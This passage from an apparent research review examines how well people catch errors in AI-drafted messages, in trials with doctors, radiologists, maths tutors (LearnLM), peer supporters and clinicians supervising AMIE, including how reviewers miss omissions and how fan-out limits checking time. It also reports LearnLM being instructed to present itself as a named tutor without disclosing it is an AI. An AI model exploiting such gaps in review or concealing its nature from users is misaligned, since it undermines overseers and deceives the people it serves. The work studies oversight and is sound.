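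The direct edits were 39 deletions, 27 substitutions and 14 additions. Doctors mostly shortened the drafts, which makes them easier to read but would not have fixed the chest-pain reply. One ophthalmologist said that when she wrote from scratch she always wondered, "Am I forgetting something?" Another described editing as finding a way through "a maze of information". If these experiences are typical, reviewers working from a draft may focus on its contents and be less likely to notice what is missing. The raters still found the draft-based answers more complete, so for routine questions the drafts' thoroughness may have outweighed this effect.

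Doctors made more changes when editing by instruction, revising 51 of the 144 drafts (35%). This method also introduced a new source of error, because the AI failed to carry out the instruction correctly in five cases. One doctor asked it to remove the third sentence and it removed the second. The screen highlighted every change, which helped the doctors notice these mistakes. Without highlighting, a reviewer would have to reread the whole answer after each instruction.

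Three of the doctors did one session on their phones, although the researchers had asked them to use a computer. All three found correcting text on a phone so awkward that they preferred giving instructions. One complained about how long he or she had to hold down the delete key to remove a passage. Even minor physical effort like this can affect which errors people correct.

### Planted errors in an annotation task

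*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment that used planted errors to test how effort affects reviewers' performance. Each of the 2,784 participants, who were paid online workers, looked at ten tables from company reports. Beside each table was a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had in fact written all the figures. They measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, cites the experiment.

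How often participants caught an error depended on its type. They caught 82% of the figures with a typing error, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for counting emissions, even though every screen had a summary of the rules at the bottom. Lack of knowledge also led participants to reject a correct figure. It looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

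A reviewer of drafts could show a similar pattern, easily catching a misspelled drug name but catching a wrong judgment about urgency much less often. The percentages don't apply to draft review, because the workers were not specialists, the answer was always in the table in front of them, more than half of the figures they checked were wrong, and nobody was waiting for a reply.

Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was about the same, at 68% compared with 66%. Having to type seems to have made participants less willing to reject figures, with little effect on how well they could tell correct figures from wrong ones. An approval queue also makes rejecting more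 work than approving, because approving a draft takes one click and repairing it takes a minute or more. The extra missed errors matter more there than in the experiment.

People's attitudes made a larger difference than the experimental changes. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on AI and automation a week or more earlier. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Sceptics were more accurate, even though they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues did not assign these attitudes at random, so something else associated with scepticism could explain the result. Still, a clinic that asks for volunteers to try out AI drafts could get the reviewers least likely to question them.

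Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a bonus of 75 pence, on top of a fee of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%, but the offer made no meaningful difference. This is a weak test of the proposal by Yin and colleagues to pay reviewers for every planted error they correct, because the bonus was small and most participants could not win it.

Early experience with the AI made no clear difference either. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, yet both groups performed about equally well on the rest. Three examples may be too few to build or destroy trust, whereas a nurse who has approved hundreds of good drafts has far more reason to relax.

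### Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion

Studies of radiologists are closer to clinical work in that the reviewers are experts. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described earlier, even the most experienced readers often followed wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the moderately experienced group rated 81.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong. A pilot study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, found a similar drop, from 78% to 28%.

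Part of such a gap could arise because the suggestions were wrong mainly on difficult cases, where radiologists would have done worse anyway. Comparing the results with readings of the same cases without AI avoids this problem. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* made this comparison for chest X-rays, and so did an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes.

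| Experiment | Measure | Without AI | With wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* | Abnormalities missed | 2.7% | 20.7–33.0% |
| The same | Normal X-rays called abnormal | 51.4% | 80.5–86.0% |
| Eye-tracking study in *Augmentation or erosion?* | Cancers found | 71% | 39% |

The radiologists who read chest X-rays found nearly all of the abnormalities without AI. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between a fifth and a third. A hospital that tested its staff without AI would therefore have overestimated how well they would catch the AI's omissions. Without AI, the radiologists also called half of the normal X-rays abnormal. They were evidently using a very low threshold, and that many false alarms would be unworkable in ordinary practice.

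The eye-tracking result is even more closely related to omissions in a draft. The AI was supposed to mark suspicious areas, and the table covers the cancers it failed to mark. Readers only had to keep looking at unmarked areas, not resist a false statement, yet they found just over half as many of these cancers as they had found unaided. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

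Radiologists in the mammography pilot did not always defer to the AI, but when they disagreed with a suggestion, they were wrong 70% of the time. Consulting the AI raised their share of correct decisions only from 61% to 65%, while the AI's suggestions were right 73% of the time. The radiologists lost accuracy both by accepting bad suggestions and by rejecting good ones. A reviewer could likewise make a draft worse by editing out sound advice.

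These experiments are not much like a conversation. The AI rates or marks an image without a written explanation, and the reader can examine the image independently. A nurse can likewise read the patient's message herself, but she may not know what he left out.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice from a language model

Trials with language models use written cases instead of images. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI. They worked through six cases and could consult a language model if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the model's advice on three cases. This group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered advice.

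The course had not made the physicians immune to bad advice, but without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell from the trial whether it gave them some protection. Training may also help doctors benefit from good advice without helping them reject bad advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent research in which language models seemed more useful to doctors who had received such training.

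People can also fail to benefit from good AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes another trial, in which 50 physicians worked on complex cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some with only ordinary resources. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The researchers suggested that the physicians had asked poor questions, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations.

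The scoring of these trials can also overstate automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation, trainee radiologists received deliberately wrong AI readings, and any answer that matched the AI's wrong one counted as automation bias. This includes answers from trainees who would have made the same mistake alone. The chest X-ray study shows why an unaided reading of the same case is useful, because comparing the two readings separates errors the AI caused from those it failed to prevent.

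*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Their accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases, so the failure to catch errors may not be specific to AI drafts. A clinic could see the same problem if junior staff wrote the drafts and nurses approved them. Labelling a draft as AI-written may not be much of a safeguard. The oncologists made more changes to drafts they believed an AI had written, but poor drafts may have looked more like an AI's work to them.

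In all of these trials, doctors asked for or received advice and then had to give their own answer. Approving a draft requires less, because the answer is already written and a nurse can send a complete reply by clicking "approve" without thinking.

### How a draft affects the person who edits it

A draft can change what reviewers believe as well as what they send. One of the ophthalmologists told Sharma and colleagues that the AI's answers "can manipulate our thinking". Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their own opinions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), paid online workers who labelled deliberately ambiguous material were drawn towards a language model's suggestions. The study leaves open whether experts would hold to their own views more firmly.

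This influence makes it risky to rely on reviewers' own ratings of drafts, because the draft may already have anchored them. The oncologists rated each draft only after working on it. If they had judged the urgency of the patient's message before seeing the draft, the experiment would have shown whether the draft changed their minds.

Drafts also tend to leave out what a doctor knows about a particular place or patient. One surgeon said that a rural patient who asks about swimming may mean in a well, while a city patient means in a pool, and that he would answer them differently. The AI drafted the same answer for both. Some of his colleagues preferred uniform answers, and a hospital might too, because patients then get the same advice whichever doctor replies. But if the uniform answer is wrong for rural patients, all of them will get wrong advice, and the reviewer is the only person who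 might know.

### Closer to a live conversation

None of the experiments above planted harmful messages in a live chat, a customer service exchange or a crisis line. In these settings, a reviewer has to remember what the other person said earlier and decide while that person waits.

In Corti and Gillespie's "echoborg" experiments, a person speaks a chatbot's words to someone else. These experiments can show how people respond to a speaker who only relays words, but they can't measure how often reviewers catch bad drafts, because the speaker's task is to repeat the words, not check them.

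The diagnostic copilot study is closer to a live check. In simulated consultations, an AI made spoken suggestions while physicians were still gathering information and forming their first ideas about the diagnosis. The study reports signs of overreliance. But the physicians decided what to say to the patient, so they were taking advice during a conversation rather than vetting an AI's messages before or after it sent them.

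*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) studied time pressure by giving people 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to make a prediction with an AI's answer in front of them. Participants were told that the AI was 85% accurate, but it was right in only about two thirds of the test cases. In some cases, the AI was wrong and participants had learned enough to know better. Beck and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that people anchor more strongly on an AI's answer when they have little time to decide. The longest limit in the 2020 experiment is still shorter than the roughly 40 seconds a supervisor needs just to read a 150-word reply.

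## Trials in which a person approves or edits each AI message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial at five UK secondary schools in which tutors checked an AI's messages while students waited for replies. LearnLM is an AI model that Google adapted for teaching, and Eedi is an education company that runs an online maths platform where students can chat with human tutors. The seventeen tutors were qualified teachers, and they reviewed all 3,617 messages that LearnLM drafted. The trial gives much better evidence about what the students learned than about how often tutors missed a bad draft.

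### How the trial worked

The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15. They worked through short units of multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option corresponded to a particular misunderstanding. A student who got the first question of a unit wrong received help and then tried the same question again. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive pre-written hints and 74 to receive tutoring by chat. Each time one of these 74 began a chat, the platform randomly assigned the tutor either to write alone or to supervise LearnLM.

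In a supervised chat, LearnLM drafted each message and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it. Tutors had to revise a draft until they would be satisfied to send it themselves. LearnLM's prompt contained the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding. It also contained instructions to ask short guiding questions and not to give away the answer.

Both kinds of chat looked the same to students. The researchers had explained beforehand that tutors might use AI, but LearnLM was instructed to act as a named tutor and avoid the words "bot" and "AI". A student could not have known whether a tutor had read a draft before approving it.

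### Effects on learning

The table gives the estimated success rates with 95% credible intervals. Each true rate has a 95% chance of lying within its interval if the statistical model is right.

| Outcome | Guessing | Hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second try | 33.3% | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 66.7% | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
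| Got the first question of the next unit right | 25% | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

Students corrected their mistakes far more often after a chat than after a hint, and supervised LearnLM did about as well as tutors writing alone. On a new topic in the next unit, students did 5.5 percentage points better after a supervised chat than after one with a tutor alone. The interval for this difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so supervised chats may have had no advantage, though the LearnLM Team put the probability of one at 93.6%.

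The real uncertainty may be greater because the 74 students in the tutoring group took part in 971 of the chats behind the first two outcomes, and a student's ability or mood can affect several chats at once. The researchers adjusted for each student's earlier performance, but the analysis they describe otherwise treats the chats as separate observations. Eedi calls the trial "a small first study" and says it isn't definitive proof that AI tutoring works. In *Launched*, Eedi announced a second trial with 1,525 students in ten UK schools.

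Some tutors may also have changed how they taught during the trial. Three of the five tutors the researchers interviewed said they had learned from LearnLM's way of asking questions. If they applied this when writing without LearnLM, the trial would have understated LearnLM's advantage.

No students received LearnLM's messages unchecked, which is understandable in a trial with children, so we can't tell how much the tutors' checking contributed to the results. The researchers could have investigated this at no risk to students by asking other teachers to rate the original drafts and the edited messages without telling them which was which.

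### What the tutors changed

Tutors sent 2,691 drafts (74.4%) unchanged and edited or rewrote the other 926. They sent 76.4% with either no changes or changes to only one or two characters, usually an emoji. The median edit altered 59 characters, or about ten words. The ophthalmologists who directly edited answers about cataract surgery left a similar share of drafts unchanged.

The most common reason for an edit, at 44.3%, was the pace of the lesson. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had found the answer and wanted to move on. All five tutors interviewed raised this problem, and one said that students often got frustrated and lost interest.

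Another 33.6% of edits made a message clearer or corrected its facts or context. For example, LearnLM drafted a question asking a student what subtracting 0 from 20 meant on a particular graph, and the tutor changed it to ask how many students were in the class. Tutors changed the tone in 19.5% of edits. They liked to greet students they had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because its prompt contained nothing about earlier chats. One tutor found its emojis "a bit fake".

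The share of drafts that people edit is therefore a poor measure of how many harmful ones they catch. Nearly all of these edits improved messages that would have done little or no damage. They weren't false alarms either, because the tutors weren't treating the drafts as dangerous. Even an edit as small as removing an emoji shows that the tutor looked at the draft, but the edits don't show how carefully, if at all, tutors read the drafts they left unchanged.

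### The safety audit

The LearnLM Team report that a review after the trial found no harmful or risky content and five factual errors, or 0.1% of the 3,617 drafts. In places they describe this as an audit of "the full corpus" of messages. But according to their detailed account of the methods, the researchers counted the drafts that tutors had approved unchanged and examined only the ones that tutors had edited or rewritten.

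Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first suggested a reason for each edit. Two researchers turned its suggestions into a set of categories, two tutors checked the category for each pair of original and edited messages, and a researcher rechecked the results. During this process, tutors flagged anything harmful or false. The results section likewise says that tutors reviewed "the corpus of edits and re-writes".

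The five errors therefore came from the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. Nobody appears to have looked for errors in the 2,691 drafts that tutors approved. The 0.1% figure is a minimum because it divides the errors found in the changed drafts by the total number of drafts.

In all five cases, the tutor corrected the error before sending the message. Three of the drafts misstated what the student was working on or had answered. In one of these, LearnLM wrote that a student had chosen "Certain" instead of "Impossible". A fourth draft gave the student's answer for the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor changed it to 3. The fifth contained the Chinese word for triangle.

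The audit can't show what share of all errors the tutors caught. A tutor who misses an error will usually approve the draft, so the drafts the researchers checked were the least likely to contain missed errors. The tutors had corrected 100% of the errors the audit found, but that figure would be the same if they had missed fifty others in drafts the researchers didn't check.

The finding of no harmful content is still good evidence that abusive or sexual messages were very rare or absent. Tutors would probably have noticed such messages and changed them, and the audit included the drafts that tutors changed. It is less informative about subtler failures, such as praise for a wrong answer or a reply that ignores a student's distress, because a tutor in a hurry might approve those. The learning results suggest that serious teaching errors weren't common, but a handful of bad messages would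 hardly have affected those results.

LearnLM also had an easier and less risky task than an AI that answers patients. Its prompt included an explanation of the correct answer, and a mistake would usually confuse a student for a few minutes. The LearnLM Team warn that success in maths is weak evidence of how well it would do in subjects such as history or literature, where answers are more open to interpretation.

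### What a random audit would add

The researchers could have estimated how many errors the supervisors missed by asking teachers who hadn't supervised those chats to check a random sample of approved drafts, reading each one with the conversation before it. If the teachers found no errors in 300 drafts, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of approved drafts contained one, because if 1% did, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

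Even with this clean result, the tutors could have missed about 27 factual errors (1% of 2,691), roughly five times the five they corrected. The table shows what share of factual errors the tutors would have caught under different results.

| Errors in 300 approved drafts | Estimated errors in all 2,691 | Implied hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, with an upper limit of about 27 | 100%, with a lower limit of about 16% |
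| 1 | 9 | 36% |
| 3 | 27 | 16% |

At a minute each, reading 300 drafts would take five hours, and reading all 2,691 would take about 45. Reading them all would remove the sampling uncertainty, though the auditors might also overlook some errors. Spending 45 hours seems reasonable for a trial whose title says that AI tutoring can be safe.

### How many conversations one person can handle

When asked about LearnLM's most useful feature, 14 of the 17 tutors chose the ability to support several students at once. Robotics researchers have long studied a similar problem, the number of robots one person can operate at once, which they call fan-out. The idea applies equally to conversations.

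Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related this number to two quantities that a researcher can estimate. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising drones, writes the formula as

FO = AT / IT

Activity time (AT) is the average interval between the moments when one drone needs attention. Interaction time (IT) is the average time a person takes to deal with the drone, including the time to understand the situation. In the drone study, for example, a pilot needed about 33 seconds to take manual control, plus an estimated 5 seconds to understand the situation.

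Another version uses neglect time, NT, which is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance becomes unacceptable. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed neglect time as a measure of a robot's autonomy. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits them with the formula

FO = (NT + IT) / IT

The two versions agree if activity time runs from the start of one interaction to the start of the next.

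If a student takes 60 seconds to read and answer a message, and the tutor takes 20 seconds to read the answer and check the AI's next draft, the tutor can handle (60 + 20) / 20 = 4 chats at once. If the tutor only glances at each draft for five seconds, the fan-out rises to 13. A company that judged its reviewers by fan-out alone would therefore favour those who checked least. A tutor who approves a wrong message may also never find out, whereas an operator who neglects a robot may soon see it stop or go the wrong way.

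The formula also leaves out other limits on attention. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), people in Olsen and Wood's studies gained little from having more than about eight simulated robots, though the limit probably depends on the task. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in simulations that operators may be more effective when working below their maximum capacity.

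Reviewers need spare capacity because people don't write at regular intervals. If four students reply at once, the tutor can read only one reply at a time. Overload causes delays when the tutor must approve messages before they are sent, and leaves messages unchecked when the tutor supervises live.

### Seconds per draft

The Eedi trial couldn't measure workload because tutors switched between supervising and writing alone within the same hour. The LearnLM Team later ran a simulation with 12 tutors. Six worked as usual while the other six played students and opened a new chat every minute, until the working tutor pressed a help button or a "student" noticed more than a minute of inactivity. The researchers then counted the open chats.

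Tutors had an average of 2.3 chats open at that point when writing alone and 3.5, about 50% more, when supervising LearnLM. But the supervised chats lasted longer, at 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9, so the estimated number of sessions an hour rose by only 16%, from 35.4 to 41.2. The estimated cost of a session, including the cost of running the model, fell from just under £1 to 86 pence.

These estimates are optimistic about the workload a tutor could sustain. The simulation counted how many chats a tutor had when they stopped coping, but the calculation assumes a tutor could handle that many for a whole hour. The researchers call the exercise informal, and it measured speed, not whether tutors still caught errors.

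Even so, the figures give a rough idea of how long a tutor can spend on each draft. At 41.2 sessions an hour, a tutor has about 87 seconds for each session. The time per draft depends on how many drafts a session contains, which the LearnLM Team don't state directly. They say that a typical supervised session had about eight conversation turns, but don't make clear whether a turn is any message or only one of LearnLM's.

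| Basis for the estimate | Drafts per session | Seconds per draft |
|---|---|---|
| All eight turns are drafts | 8 | 11 |
| 3,617 drafts divided by 467 supervised sessions | 7.7 | 11 |
| Stated computing cost per session | 5 | 17 |
| Student and LearnLM alternate over eight turns | 4 | 22 |

The estimate of 7.7 is an upper limit because the 3,617 drafts come from the whole trial, while the 467 sessions are only those in the analysis of learning, which left out chats that students had requested themselves. The estimate of five is the stated cost of a session, half a US cent, divided by the cost of one draft at the reported prices and message lengths. All four estimates also depend on the assumption that the simulated chats were about as long as the real ones.

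A tutor at full capacity would therefore have between 11 and 22 seconds to read the student's latest message, recall the conversation, check the draft and make any changes. This may be enough for an experienced maths teacher, since LearnLM was instructed to write short messages, and reading 25 words takes about six seconds. A nurse couldn't finish reading a 150-word reply in that time. Nurses given as many simultaneous chats as these tutors had would have little choice but to pass on the AI's replies without checking them.

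LearnLM also saved the tutors less effort than one would expect from the number of chats they had open. A tutor writing alone at 35.4 sessions an hour spends about 102 seconds on each, and supervising LearnLM reduced that time by only about one seventh. Much of the work may be following what the student is thinking, which a tutor has to do whether or not an AI writes the first draft. If a service requires larger time savings, tutors may have to spend less time following the student's thinking.

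### Help that the tutor can ignore

In a supervised Eedi chat, the tutor had to act on an AI draft for every message. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Tutor CoPilot*, tested a tool that gave suggestions only when the tutor clicked a button. Working with the company FEV Tutor, they randomly assigned tutors who taught maths by text chat to have the tool or work as usual. Their analysis covers 783 tutors, 1,013 students at nine US schools and 4,136 sessions.

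When the tutor clicked for suggestions, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote three possible replies based on the lesson topic and the last ten messages of the chat. Each followed a different teaching strategy, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question. The tutor could edit a suggestion, ask for another or write something else.

Students passed the short test at the end of a session 66% of the time when their tutor had the tool and 62% when the tutor did not. The difference was larger for tutors with low ratings before the trial, whose students passed 65% of the time with the tool and 56% without it. The tool had no detectable effect on end-of-year test scores, but most students had little or no contact with tutors who had access to it.

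Tutors used the tool in only 29% of the sessions where it was available. Wang and colleagues estimate that using it raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points, which is roughly the overall gain of 4 points divided by 29%. This assumes the tool made no difference when tutors didn't click on it. The tutors with access had also received two or three weeks of extra training with examples of students' mistakes, which might have helped them even without the tool, though Wang and colleagues expected any effect of the training to be small.

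The trial did not measure how many of the AI's suggestions were wrong or harmful, or how many of those reached a student. In interviews, some tutors said they had to simplify suggestions that were "too smart" for the student's grade. These tutors were evidently reading the suggestions, but they were commenting on difficulty, not accuracy. The platform stored each suggestion with the conversation before it, so the suggestions could have been audited.

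Making help optional limits how much AI text there is to check. Tutors with access clicked on the tool a few thousand times in sessions that contained more than 170,000 messages. But a tutor may ask for help because they don't know how to explain something, which also makes it hard for them to notice a wrong explanation. The low-rated tutors whose students gained most from the tool could also have been the least able to check its suggestions, but the trial can't show whether they were.

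### Suggestions for people who support others online

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested a tool called HAILEY on mental health support messages, which could do more harm than a confusing maths explanation. For their paper, *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support*, they recruited 300 users of TalkLife, an online service where people with mental health problems support each other. Each participant replied to ten existing posts. The researchers ran the study outside TalkLife to protect its users.

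All participants first had brief training in empathy. Those in the HAILEY group could then click for help while writing, and the tool would suggest sentences to insert or replacements for what they had written. They could also ignore the tool and send a reply entirely in their own words.

Other TalkLife users compared replies from the two groups. They judged the reply written with HAILEY more empathic 47% of the time, the one written without it more empathic 37% of the time, and the two equal in the remaining cases. A computer model that scored empathy from 0 to 6 gave averages of 1.77 with HAILEY and 1.48 without it, an increase of nearly 20%. The increase was about 39% among participants who said they found it hard to write supportive replies.

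Sharma, Lin and colleagues could classify how 116 of the 139 people in the HAILEY group used the AI. Of those 116, 22% never asked for a suggestion, and only 3% always asked for one and used it. The researchers take this as a sign that people didn't rely too much on the AI. It could equally mean that many suggestions weren't useful, and it doesn't show whether people recognised the bad ones.

Unlike the Tutor CoPilot trial, this one recorded some possible harm, because participants could flag anything that seemed inappropriate or unsafe. They flagged about 56 (2.88%) of the 1,939 responses to requests for help. Most flags concerned irrelevant suggestions or unclear posts, but the researchers found six cases that needed further attention. In one, a post about self-harm had passed the safety filter because its author put spaces between the letters of a word. One suggestion included a term related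 to self-harm, and another was insulting. The other three involved swear words.

These flags record only what participants noticed and chose to report. A participant who accepted a harmful suggestion because it seemed kind would have had no reason to flag it. The researchers also tried to filter out all posts about suicide and self-harm beforehand, so the trial can't show how well people check AI suggestions when a mistake could be fatal.

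Sharma, Lin and colleagues conclude that such tools can improve replies "without increasing the risk of harmful responses". The trial doesn't establish the claim about risk, because its main comparison measured empathy in the finished replies, not harm. For example, sympathetic replies to a man who complains about his doctor every night could score well for empathy and still encourage him to stop his treatment.

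## Trials in which clinicians oversee a conversational AI

Doctors have also overseen AI systems that talk to patients directly. In one trial, they watched each chat live. In others, they reviewed the AI's advice before the patient received it, rated its messages within minutes of the AI sending them, or contacted people after the chatbot made a mistake. All of these trials report how often the doctors stepped in, which can differ from how often something went wrong.

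### Watching 100 chats in a Boston clinic

Brodeur and colleagues tested live supervision at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. Patients who had booked an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE, a diagnostic system from Google, up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms and medical history, then listed possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. It also suggested next steps if patients asked.

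One of seven trained internal medicine physicians watched each chat from beginning to end. The patient shared their screen over a video call, while the physician stayed on the line with camera and microphone off. The physician had to interrupt for any of four reasons:

- immediate concern about harm to the patient or others
- significant emotional distress related to the chat
- potential for clinical harm
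- a request from the patient to stop

After the chat, the physician spoke to the patient on the same call, answered questions and corrected any errors.

The supervisors didn't stop any of the 100 completed chats, but they made remarks to patients on three occasions, either during the chat or at its end. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's description of the patient's past operation as upcoming. Two of the three remarks concerned urgency, which was also the main problem in the harmful drafts that GPT-4 wrote for the oncologists.

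The conversation after the chat made corrections much more likely to work. Supervisors couldn't keep patients from reading a harmful message, but patients were still on the call when the chat ended and had an appointment within days, so a correction would usually reach them before they acted on bad advice. This also gave supervisors a reason to let the patient finish the chat before correcting an error that could wait ten minutes.

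### Patients the trial left out

The man with chest pain would never have reached AMIE, because clinic staff had already judged that no participant needed emergency care. The trial also excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. AMIE had not been validated for psychiatric problems, even in simulations. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't study how AMIE handles real patients who need an emergency department.

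Screening by the reason for the appointment missed two of the 114 patients who started. During the chat, one turned out to meet an exclusion criterion related to pregnancy, and the other met one related to mental health. Both wanted to discuss something different from the reason in their records. The researchers counted them as exclusions, not safety stops. A service that uses this kind of screening to keep difficult cases away from its AI should expect some to get through.

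Participants also had to speak English, use the clinic's online portal and have a computer, because the screen sharing didn't work on phones. They tended to be younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. They knew that a doctor was watching, which Brodeur and colleagues think may have discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can lead a language model to give worse advice.

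### Interpreting zero stops

Supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, so we can say with 95% confidence that they would stop fewer than about 3% of chats like these, using the same calculation as for the clean audit of tutoring drafts. Midway through, the researchers replaced AMIE's underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. Each model was used in about 50 chats, so the upper limit for either one alone is about 6%.

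These limits apply to how often supervisors act rather than how often something goes wrong. The share of chats they rightly stop is the share with a serious problem, multiplied by the share of those problems they notice and act on. Nobody planted harmful messages in the chats, so we can't separate these two shares. The table shows how many chats could have had a serious problem if supervisors caught different shares of them.

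| Share of problem chats that supervisors would stop | Highest share of chats with a serious problem, given no stops in 100 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 30% |

The bottom row is implausible for a system that other physicians later rated highly. The middle rows are more plausible, because reviewers in several of the experiments described earlier missed half or more of some kinds of error.

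Because the supervisors stopped no chats, they also raised no false alarms. This could mean that every chat was fine or that the supervisors had a high threshold for interrupting. Stopping a chat in front of a patient is a drastic step, and a supervisor who expects to speak to the patient soon may reserve it for the worst cases.

Researchers could measure how often clinicians catch harmful messages, without putting patients at risk, by planting such messages in simulated chats with actors. A cheaper option would be to have a second physician read all 100 transcripts and apply the same four criteria.

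### What later ratings found

Other physicians read the transcripts, but they rated the quality of the conversation and didn't apply the stop criteria. Three of them rated each of the 98 chats whose patients later attended their appointments. Some had also worked as supervisors, but none rated a chat they had supervised.

They found gaps in AMIE's questions that the supervisors had let pass. Its questions about family history received an unfavourable rating in four chats, those about past illnesses in two, and those about medication in one. No chat received an unfavourable rating for the accuracy of AMIE's explanations or for its care of the patient's welfare.

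These ratings make it unlikely that supervisors let through many plainly dangerous messages, but they don't rule out a few. Each chat's score is the median of three physicians' ratings, so it could still be excellent if only one physician noticed a dangerous omission. The lowest rating would be more informative about rare harms.

Doctors also rated AMIE higher than patients did on all four items both groups scored, including empathy and the patient's welfare. A supervisor who reads only the text may likewise overestimate how well a patient is coping.

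The researchers checked the patients' records eight weeks after their appointments. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of 98 cases. In the other ten, patients had seen a list without it. It is unclear whether the supervisors should have caught these omissions, because neither they nor AMIE could examine the patient or order tests.

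Physicians also compared AMIE's treatment plans with those of the patients' own doctors, without knowing which were which. Two of AMIE's plans received an unfavourable rating for safety and none of the doctors' did, though the overall difference in safety ratings wasn't statistically significant. AMIE wrote these plans only for research and they never appeared in the chats, so the supervisors couldn't have stopped them. The two unfavourable ratings suggest that supervisors would have had more to catch if AMIE had given patients its full advice.

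### The work of supervising and the second check

Five of the seven supervisors gave interviews. They said they mostly observed once a chat was under way. Setup took more effort, because many patients needed help with logging in, microphones and screen sharing. Older patients often took longer, partly because they typed slowly and had more medicines and illnesses to describe. The supervisors' safety worries were hypothetical. They thought AMIE might misjudge an urgent case, reinforce a patient's health anxiety or give too long a list of diagnoses in a complex case.

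The trial was an easy test of vigilance. Seven physicians shared 100 chats over about seven months, around 14 each, so they weren't watching uneventful chats all day. Equally capable physicians who supervised full-time might do worse.

This arrangement also took a great deal of physicians' time. Each chat needed one physician for the setup, the whole chat and the conversation afterwards, and the patient still saw another doctor later. Brodeur and colleagues call the arrangement resource-intensive but suggest it as a gold standard for overseeing what an AI tells patients.

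If each physician covered several chats, AMIE's confidence estimates would be a poor guide to which ones needed the most attention. The estimates rose during the chats whether or not AMIE's leading diagnosis was right, and its uncertainty didn't differ significantly between correct and incorrect diagnoses.

The doctor at the appointment was never the physician who had supervised the chat, and so could have provided a second check. The clinic was meant to send this doctor the transcript and a summary beforehand. But in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, doctors said they hadn't had a chance to read either. Research staff had to store each transcript securely and email it, because AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's records.

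The other 38 visits had no survey, so the surveys indicate that the doctor had a chance to read the material for only 44 of 98 visits. A doctor who hasn't read it can still examine the patient and reach the right diagnosis, but she can't correct something AMIE told the patient unless the patient mentions it.

### Withholding advice until a doctor has reviewed it

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version of AMIE that doesn't need a doctor to watch the chat. This version, g-AMIE ("guardrailed" AMIE), asks about symptoms and medical history but must not give the patient an individual diagnosis or recommendation. A second AI component checks each reply for such advice before the patient sees it and can rewrite the reply up to three times.

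When g-AMIE has enough information, it ends the chat, writes a clinical note with likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor reads the note and message alongside the transcript, can edit them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The doctor therefore approves the advice before the patient receives it, but g-AMIE asks its questions with a software filter and no human approval.

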